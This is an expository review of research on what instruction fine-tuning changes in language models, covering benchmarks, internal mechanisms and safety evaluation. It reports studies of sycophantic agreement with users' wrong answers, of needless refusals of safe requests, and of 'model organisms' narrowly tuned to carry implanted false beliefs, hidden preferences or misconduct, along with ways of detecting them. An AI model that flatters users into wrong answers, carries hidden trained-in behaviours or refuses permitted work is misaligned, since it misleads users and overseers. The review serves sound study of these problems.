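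The 43% result against GPT-4 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes ties. The workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright in the other 57% of cases. The test was also limited. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, after considerable contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts. The team chose by hand which saved version of the model to use, and its more detailed grading covered only 50 answers. None of these tests systematically checked whether the model could solve hard maths or coding problems. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models had also impressed crowd workers while doing far worse than ChatGPT on benchmarks.

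### Making an assistant without instruction tuning

If tuning mostly selects a style, other ways of selecting it should also work. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how often a base model and its tuned version disagree. They had the tuned model write an answer, then at each position gave the base model the question and the answer so far and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The others were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models disagreed most near the start of an answer.

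It is easy to read too much into these percentages. The base model predicts each token from what the tuned model has already written, which settles much of what should come next. A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is good. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a weak chess engine that chooses the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, though the other 5% of moves could still be very difficult to find.

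Lin and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence. They placed a fixed 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, before every question to a base model. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a detailed list where useful, and a summary. GPT-4 scored the answers to the questions from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The table gives the average scores.

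| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did better than the developers' own tuning. It also made Llama-2-7B much safer, raising its safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 with eight sample answers. However, judge models tend to give higher scores to the style the prompt demonstrates. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, maths and agent tasks may still require tuning.

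URIAL still shows the model some instructions paired with answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed the pairing by training Llama-2-7B on only the answers in an expanded LIMA dataset, with the user's turn left empty. A judge model compared this model with one trained on the complete pairs. The answers-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of the time. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment that also left out the marker opening the user's turn, and the models could still follow instructions.

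One possible explanation is that answers often begin by restating the question, which could still teach the model how questions and answers are connected. Just under 10% of LIMA's answers do this. Hewitt and colleagues rewrote the data to remove most of the restatements, and the result for a second model, OLMo-7B, hardly changed. They also tested whether models give the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it gave other continuations, such as more questions, a higher probability than any answer.

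A pretrained model can start following general instructions even when all its training examples are of one narrow kind. Llama-2-7B trained only on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked about the names of US states, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. Training on school maths problems gave a win rate of 23.7%, but training on chess games gave only 2.1%, and that model answered almost everything with more chess. Hewitt and colleagues also got the base model to follow instructions without any training. They multiplied its token probabilities by factors from three handwritten rules, which made the end of the answer more likely as it got longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. The model with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons.

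Those win rates are against a modest baseline, a 7-billion-weight model tuned on about a thousand examples. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included instructions. This is less of a worry for OLMo-7B, which gave similar results and whose developers hadn't deliberately included any. A base model tuned for one narrow purpose may well become a general assistant, so Hewitt and colleagues advise testing its safety as if it were one.

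### Skills that keep improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that the hypothesis looked convincing because researchers had mostly tested chat. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that require several steps. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, roughly according to a power law:

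P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, raising it from 20% to 32%, for example. The law can't hold indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%, but the researchers didn't see scores level off after a thousand examples, as the hypothesis suggests they would.

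They also showed that a preference test can be badly misleading. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o was evidently favouring the LIMA copy's chatty presentation.

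When they sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake, format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as they added more. This is strong evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough, but weaker evidence against the claim that the ability comes from pretraining, because a model may have a skill and use it unreliably. The extra examples could be teaching the model to multiply, or making it more reliable at multiplication it could already do. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two explanations, and much of the disagreement about the hypothesis is over which one is right.

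Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from the rest by restricting where the model could change. They froze every layer of the Llama 2 base models except the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into token scores. They then trained a change to that matrix to bring the base model's predictions as close as possible to those of the chat version. Such a change can make some words more likely than others, but it can't alter how earlier layers combine information from different tokens. These are the results for the 13-billion-weight model.

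| Test | Base model | Output layer changed | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Across this model and the 7-billion-weight version, changing the output layer recovered 58% of the improvement in maths, 78% in truthfulness and all of it in safety. Refusing harmful requests therefore seems to require much less change inside the model than reasoning does, at least for the direct requests in this test.

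One maths problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked through the problem step by step and correctly found $204, $160 and $330, but then gave the total as $894. The chat version got the right answer, $694. The better layout had brought out most of the method, and the remaining error was a single wrong digit, which would barely affect a count of changed tokens.

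### Measuring the claim in bits

Part of the trouble is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable, the length of a computer program. They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score on average:

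C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to contain everything it needs. Conditional complexity instead lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The first quantity minus the second is the amount of information that the model contains about the task.

Their running example is school maths questions, such as "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" A program that solves 90% of these without a model would have to interpret ordinary English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If the shortest such program took up a gigabyte, one that could use a pretrained model might need only a kilobyte, because it would only have to load the model, put a few solved problems before each question and print the answer. The model would then supply all but a millionth of the information.

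In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model can score highly on many complex and useful tasks. Nobody can compute the exact complexity, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. But the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the complexity, so the researchers looked for three kinds of short program.

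- **Training data:** the program contains compressed examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- **Adapter weights:** the program contains a finished LoRA adapter and attaches it to the model.
- **A prompt:** the program contains a compressed prompt, such as URIAL's, and places it before each question.

The measured size included the Python script and any stored data or weights, but not standard software libraries. The model itself compresses the text, so text it already predicts well takes up little space.

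#### Results for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. They used versions saved at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The Olmo 3 versions were saved before its developers deliberately added instructions and written-out reasoning to the training data, so they were a fairer test of what ordinary pretraining provides.

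On GSM8K, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any adaptation. A 545-byte program raised the largest Olmo's score to 72.2%. Most of that program must have been the script itself, since the script for prompting takes 463 bytes. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with little more than 1.25 megabytes, compared with the tens of terabytes of data used to pretrain them.

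Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed training data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. LIMA, URIAL and LoRA can therefore be compared on a single scale, program length. Researchers had cited each as separate evidence for the hypothesis, but all three can be seen as ways of giving a model a small amount of information.

The researchers then compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. With random weights, the 7-billion-weight Olmo could reach only 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they tried. Pretraining raised its best achievable score to 67.6%, but reaching that score needed a program of about 625 kilobytes. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, to reach its best score of 58.4%. After post-training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about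 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for either post-trained model.

Post-training therefore made it easy to get the good performance that pretraining had made possible. It also raised the best scores, which suggests that it did more than improve access to existing abilities. But the training data for both models had included material for GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the information in a long program could have moved into the weights, where this method doesn't count it. The researchers acknowledge this, and ran two further tasks to try to separate the effects.

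#### Which objections does this answer?

The definition answers Raghavendra and colleagues' main objection well. Because it includes a target score, it allows for 72% to take half a kilobyte and 95% to take far more. Scores can therefore keep rising with more data even when a short program is enough for most of the performance. The definition also weakens the case for treating the output layer as the boundary of what is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only that layer of Olmo 3 produced neither short programs nor high scores. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, so changing only one layer can still be a large change.

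Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for what counts as a short program or a high score, and instead report the whole trade-off between the two, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. They also can't estimate how long a program would have to be without a model, so they measure only the information that must be added to the model, not the information it already contains.

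Finding a short program can also take a lot of data. An adapter may have trained on all 395,000 available maths examples, but only the size of its finished weights counts towards the program's length. The result therefore doesn't support LIMA's more practical suggestion that customising a model takes only a few examples.

Program length also can't distinguish a skill the model already had from a small piece of new information. If an insurer raises the excess on a policy to £350, the new figure fits in a few bytes, but prompting can't retrieve it from a model that finished training before the change.

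### Teaching a model new facts

A customiser can try to add such facts by fine-tuning, but this has a side effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out what the model knew, they asked it a large set of factual questions, trying ten prompts for each and sampling many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

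The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it got worse at answering questions about other facts. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every tenth made up of familiar facts it had learned. The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. In that case, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably known before tuning if training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

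Training on answers that were new to the model for one type of question, such as "Where is this place?", could also damage its answers on other subjects, such as "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge didn't support, a form of hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews work on another possible mechanism: after a model learns a new fact, the name in the answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

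Stopping training early avoided most of the harm because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then, so it is little help when the goal is to teach those facts. Removing the unknown examples also worked, as did replacing their answers with "I don't know". When half the examples in the dataset were unknown, replacing their answers kept accuracy at 61.8% on the questions the model answered, even after long training, but the model declined to answer more than 40% of all the questions.

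Gekhman and colleagues' results support the view that most factual knowledge comes from pretraining, but contradict the idea that tuning teaches only style. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right produced better overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts it always got right (40.5%). The format was the same in both cases, so the choice of examples changed how well the model could use what it knew. The researchers tested only one model on short answers, so the size of these effects may differ for other models and tasks.

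Raghavendra and colleagues compared training a model on new facts with putting them in the prompt. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining cut-off and wrote questions that took one step beyond each event. To answer one, the model had to name the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The base model answered 37% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning on the events and 34% with the relevant event in its prompt. A copy that had first been trained on multi-step questions, all from before the cut-off, scored 55% with fine-tuning and 71% with the event in its prompt.

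The earlier training contained none of the new facts, but it made the model much better at using them. It also made supplying facts in the prompt clearly more effective than fine-tuning. The researchers always supplied the right event, which a real search program wouldn't always find, but the result still supports the usual advice to use retrieval for missing knowledge.

### When a base model scores higher than its tuned version

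If base models already have most of the ability, they should sometimes do as well as their tuned versions. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight pairs of base and tuned models with 0.6 billion to a trillion weights. They gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right (pass@20). On GSM8K, with eight solved examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. Without the examples, the tuned version scored about 33 points lower than the base version.

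On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base version of Kimi K2 scored 76.2% and the tuned version 70.1%. The base version also scored higher in three of five other pairs of base and tuned models. The results for the other two pairs are doubtful because two different base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a mistake.

Pass@20 favours models that give varied answers. Suppose one model always solves the same 90% of problems and never solves the others, so it scores 90% with either one attempt or 20. Another model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so it scores 20% with one attempt but about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰) with 20. The first model is better for someone who wants a single reliable answer, though the second can solve more of the problems. Tuning that makes a model more consistent can therefore lower its pass@20 score while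 making it more useful.

Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two kinds of model differently. They made each base model begin its attempts with different first tokens, which forces variety, but sampled from the tuned models in the ordinary way. Some of the gap on GSM8K may come from this difference. The grading software also affected the results. On a harder set of maths problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version when graded with one program, but only 0.8 points higher with another. The base models' high scores are good evidence that they can often reach the right answer, but a fair test of whether tuning made the other models worse at reasoning would have to sample both kinds in the same way.

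## What changes inside a fine-tuned model, and what stays the same?

Test scores alone can't settle whether tuning adds skills or brings out old ones, so researchers have begun comparing what models compute internally before and after tuning. Most of their results suggest that tuning tends to keep the parts of a model that produce a behaviour and change how strongly they act. The evidence comes from a handful of tasks, mostly on fairly small models, and at least one recent experiment is hard to explain this way.

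### Three ways to compare models

Most of this work is on attention heads. An attention block contains several heads, each of which runs the attention computation with its own small matrices, and the block adds their results together. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. A circuit is a set of heads that together produce some behaviour, along with the connections between them. Fine-tuning doesn't change a model's layout, so every head in the tuned model has a counterpart in the original.

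The most direct test of a head is ablation. Researchers replace the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and check whether the behaviour changes. Ablating the same number of random heads gives a baseline. Ablation can show that the behaviour depends on a head, but it removes everything the head does, including functions unrelated to the behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, other heads may have compensated. Testing every head and connection this way is slow, so researchers often first estimate each one's effect from the slope of the model's output, then check the most promising ones.

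Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies one internal state from the first run into the second. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, but gives a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Let Δ be the score of the right answer minus the score of the user's answer. The effect of patching a head is

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

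If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it, and −1.4 with it after patching one head, the effect is 0.6/6 = 0.1, so that head accounts for about a tenth of the shift. Because the prompts differ only in the opinion, patching changes only the part of the head's output that depends on it.

Researchers can also patch between models by copying an internal state from the tuned model into the original. If the original then performs better, the copied state contains at least part of the improvement. The method works only if the two models represent information in similar ways, so a failure is hard to interpret.

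The last method is subtraction. The researcher runs both models on the same text and subtracts one residual stream from the other:

δ = h_tuned − h_original

Averaging δ over many texts reveals any constant shift that tuning has added. Researchers can test whether that shift affects behaviour by adding it to the model's states while it writes, which is called steering. But changes that depend on the input can cancel out in the average. If tuning pushed the state one way on questions and the opposite way on statements, the average could be zero. Researchers also use subtraction within one model, for example to find a direction associated with refusal.

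### Evidence that tuning reuses existing circuits

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. They found a circuit for this in a base model. The same circuit was present in three fine-tuned versions and worked the same way, with some additional components. Patching between the models showed that the tuned versions did better because they had enhanced the existing mechanism. The researchers cautioned that one task and three models couldn't establish whether this was typical.

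Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already drawn a similar conclusion from very small models trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning could make a model appear to have lost an ability when it had only learned a thin "wrapper" around that ability. A little more training on a related task brought the ability back.

In a larger comparison, *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when the prompt contradicts a fact they learned in pretraining. One prompt states that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, then begins the same sentence again and leaves the model to finish it. The researchers ran base and tuned models from three families on 764 to 870 such prompts. They also tried longer passages that presented the same false claims with supporting detail.

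| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a short false claim, base | 67.5% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
| Followed a short false claim, tuned | 26.3% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Followed a longer false passage, base | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Followed a longer false passage, tuned | 95.4% | 87.8% | 99.2% |
| Heads in both models' top 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Connections in both models' top 50 | 38 | 28 | 35 |

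Tuning made the models much less likely to follow a short false claim, but barely affected their response to a well-written one. Nearly all the attention heads that mattered most for short claims were still the same after tuning. When Pandere and colleagues switched off the five heads that most favoured the prompt, the share of short false claims that Gemma followed fell from 87% to about 4% in the base version, and from 37% to about 3% in the tuned version. Switching off five random heads from the same part of the network made almost no difference on average.

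They call this "gating", meaning that tuning adjusts existing heads instead of building a new circuit. The evidence that the connections between heads stay the same is weaker, because the overlap depends on how many connections they count. In every family, eight of the ten strongest connections appeared in both models' lists, but only 52% to 64% of the top 1,000 did. They also describe an earlier study of arithmetic in which the important parts stayed the same while the connections changed.

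If the heads are the same, tools for steering a base model should also work on its tuned version. Pandere and colleagues expect this based on their results, but don't claim to have tested it.

#### Agreement with the user

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied science questions that a tuned model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong answer. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found two groups of attention heads. Early heads, starting around layer 12, carried the user's opinion to the final position in the prompt. Later heads, from layer 17 onwards, then fetched an answer biased by that opinion. Patching four early heads reduced agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5% on these questions.

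They then repeated the analysis on the base version, which already had both groups. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The late heads had nearly the same average effect before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118). The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

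Tuning therefore seems to have more than doubled the influence of heads that carry a stated opinion, while leaving answer retrieval unchanged. In the base model, following the opinion isn't necessarily a fault, because a document that states an answer usually repeats it later. The comparison covers only one pair of models. Chen and colleagues kept the wording of the opinion the same, but only the tuned model received its prompts in a chat template, which could account for some of the increase.

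#### A result that fits less well

Two models can share attention heads but depend on them to different degrees. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had models classify the same words as living or non-living more than once, with other words in between. Repeating a word made base models much more confident in the right answer, however many words came between. The benefit was generally smaller in tuned models, and in most of them it faded as the gap grew.

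Most models, both base and tuned, put extra attention on earlier uses of the word. Ren and Wang ranked attention heads by how well this attention predicted the gain in confidence, then switched off the top ten. This reduced the gain, measured as a difference in log-probability, from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3 8B, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the tuned version. The results were similar for a base and tuned pair of Qwen models with 7 billion weights each.

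Ren and Wang conclude that base and tuned models process repeated words in qualitatively different ways. The ranking may instead have missed the heads that mattered in the tuned models, where attention to earlier uses of a word hardly predicted the gain. The tuned models also received a chat template, while the base models didn't. The experiment is still a useful warning that a mechanism present in both models may not be equally important in each.

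These comparisons can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning either, because most popular tuned models have also had preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Where in the layers does the change appear?

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning alone in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They chose Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models because these have tuned versions without later preference training. They measured how similarly the base and tuned versions arranged a set of inputs at each layer, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. The average position of the internal states hardly moved in most layers but shifted sharply in the final five.

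Part of this pattern is expected, because small changes in early layers can add up in the residual stream to a large difference at the end. But the weights themselves also changed more in later layers. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model on a separate task, its attention matrices changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to read the next token directly from each layer. In the largest model, this almost never worked in the first 50 layers, but accuracy rose above 60% within the last 14. They interpret the late rise as the emergence of the ability to adapt to a task. But the rise may show only when a prediction becomes readable. Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion was already affecting Llama's eventual answer several layers before this method could read any answer.

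The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model's layers into five equal groups and attached LoRA to different groups, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. These are the scores on GSM8K's maths problems.

| Model | LoRA on all layers | Best middle group or groups |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% |
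| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% |

Training only the last fifth of the smallest model's layers gave 13.5%, while training all of them gave 19%. This agrees with the earlier finding that training only Olmo 3's output layer gave poor results. Plausibly, the middle layers do much of the problem-solving and the last layers turn the result into words.

The evidence on instruction following itself is weaker. GSM8K mainly tests maths. Zhao and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they exchanged groups of layers between base and tuned models. However, the 13-billion-weight model's score on a broad knowledge benchmark changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to show where an ability is located. Pandere and colleagues' results are also evidence against a single site for the changes, since the heads that settled conflicts with the prompt were mostly in the upper half of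 the network both before and after tuning.

### How much depends on the chat template?

A tuned model's behaviour depends on both its new weights and the chat template around its input. Researchers can separate the two effects by also running the tuned model on plain text, without the template. Maczan (2026) did this in *As a Language Model* with eight pairs of base and tuned models of 1 to 9 billion weights. Each model answered questions such as what it feels like to be that model, and a judge model recorded whether each answer contained a disclaimer (such as "I'm just a language model") or described feelings.

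| Model and input | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers describing feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The new weights raised the disclaimer rate by 24 percentage points, and the template added another 17. But the tuned models described feelings most often without the template and almost never with it. A tuned model's behaviour on plain text may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in a chat program.

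The internal states showed a similar split. Maczan averaged each model's middle-layer states in the three conditions and drew a line from the base model's average to the average of the tuned model with its template. The tuned model without its template fell between these two averages in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way from the base model. Because the line includes every difference between the two conditions, and the prompts were all about the model itself, this figure does not show that 38% of instruction tuning is in the weights. Maczan treats it only as supporting evidence.

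In a stronger test, Maczan used steering. This meant taking a model's average state when it was giving a disclaimer, subtracting its average state when it wasn't, and adding the difference to three tuned models running without a template. The disclaimer rate in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33% to 53%, about the same as with the template (52%). Gemma 2 9B also matched its own rate with the template, and Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded its own. The control, which added a random vector of the same size, worked less well for Qwen because it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points.

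A complete comparison would also run the base model with the template, but this isn't always possible. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B produces gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). Researchers have to choose between giving both models plain text, which is not how people use the tuned model, and giving each its usual input, which mixes the effects of the weights and the template. Pandere and colleagues chose plain text, so their results for the tuned models reflect the weights alone.

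### The traces that narrow training leaves

The tuned models in these comparisons had mostly trained on a broad mix of data. Training on a single narrow subject leaves much clearer traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had trained on bad advice or learned to play a word-guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

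The researchers ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the training. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer states. They translated these averages into words using the model's own predictions, and also steered the tuned model with them. For a model trained on false tips about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, this model began writing a cake recipe. For the model trained on numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty".

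Minder and colleagues tested how much these traces reveal by giving them to GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the traces and five prompts to each pair of models, GPT-5 identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the tuned models. Without the traces, it identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning left readable traces, and those from full fine-tuning were slightly stronger.

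The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its internal state towards cakes for every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the state in the direction of the shift with the original model's value. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions of ordinary web text improved in two.

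Mixing in unrelated text greatly weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 samples of web text to 40,000 training documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama.

#### What this means for models used as stand-ins

Researchers often train a model narrowly to give it a known fault, then use this "model organism" to study how such faults arise or to test methods of detecting them. A method that succeeds on a model organism may be detecting only the constant shift, and could fail on a model that acquired the same fault during broad training.

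General chat tuning doesn't seem to leave such a shift. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of one. The only possible trace was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, and they couldn't tell whether these reflected the training. They may have missed something because they didn't have the developers' data and used an open instruction dataset instead. Averaging also hides changes that vary with the input, and chat tuning probably produces mostly changes of that kind.

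Narrowly tuned models are still useful for showing that a kind of training can cause a kind of behaviour, such as the broad misconduct that can follow training on bad advice. They are less reliable as evidence of how easily someone could find the same problem in a commercial chat model. Minder and colleagues advise mixing as much unrelated data into the training set as possible without losing the behaviour under study.

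Ordinary customisation probably falls between these extremes. Minder and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images. These models had more varied training data and the traces were much fainter, but GPT-5 could still sometimes work out what the models were for. A company that publishes a customised open-weight model may therefore reveal something about its training data to anyone who has the original model.

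## How are the effects on capability and safety measured?

Comparing internal states can show where tuning changed a model, but anyone who plans to use the model also needs to know how its answers changed. Measuring this takes several kinds of test, because tuning can improve one kind of answer and make another worse. The tests also have faults, some of which get worse when the model has been fine-tuned.

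### What a sound comparison includes

Evaluators should test the exact model the customiser started from, with the same prompts and grading program they use for the tuned version. A published score for the original is a poor substitute, because changing the test set-up alone can shift the score, as it did for the untuned Qwen model in Morris and colleagues' study.

| What to measure | Typical test | Problem it can reveal |
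|---|---|---|
| The target task | Examples kept out of the training data | Tuning that didn't work |
| Unrelated abilities | Maths, coding, instruction following | Forgetting |
| Coherence | Reading a sample of answers; perplexity | Garbled or irrelevant answers |
| Harmful requests | SORRY-Bench, HarmBench, BeaverTails | Weakened refusals |
| Safe requests that sound harmful | XSTest | Needless refusals |

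The target task also determines which tuned model to test for safety. Customisers normally choose the settings and stopping point that give the best score on their task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety researchers should test models tuned the same way, because arbitrary settings may produce a model nobody would use. They note that results for two well-known methods of protecting refusals are hard to compare because the developers used different layers, learning rates, harmful questions and judge models.

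Perplexity is a rough measure of coherence. A second language model predicts each token of the answers, and the perplexity is e raised to that model's average loss per token. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if ten tokens were equally likely at each step. Perplexity is usually high for garbled text, but it can be low for a fluent answer to the wrong question.

Evaluators should also repeat the training with several seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that one set-up gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. Scores also varied when they repeated the test on a single tuned model, because the model picked its tokens partly at random.

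The number of prompts limits precision too. If a model answers a share p of n harmful requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 5%, the usual margin of error (about two standard errors) is 2 percentage points with 440 prompts and 1 point with 1,840. More prompts reduce this error but not the variation between seeds.

### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test designed to avoid relying on anyone's judgement. It has 541 prompts, each containing one to three instructions drawn from 25 types, such as "use no commas" or "write at least 400 words". A short program checks whether each instruction was followed. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions, but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. IFEval scores can use either measure, so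 comparing two scores requires knowing which one each uses.

IFEval's programs sometimes fail answers that follow the instruction. If the instruction is to end with a certain phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, the answer fails the strict check because of the extra asterisks. IFEval therefore also has a loose check, which removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and passes the answer if any version passes. This can wrongly pass an answer that is too long, because removing the first line may bring it under the limit. Neither check assesses content, so 400 words of nonsense would meet a 400-word minimum.

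A bigger problem is that developers train on the kinds of instruction that IFEval tests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test that combines 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question, with 300 real user prompts. Leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model on constraints that a program could check, including the types used in IFEval. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its share of wins on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, a decline that a customiser who looked only at IFEval would miss. Models trained this way tend to prioritise the constraint over the task. If asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word,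 for example, such a model may follow the rule but write a bad recipe.

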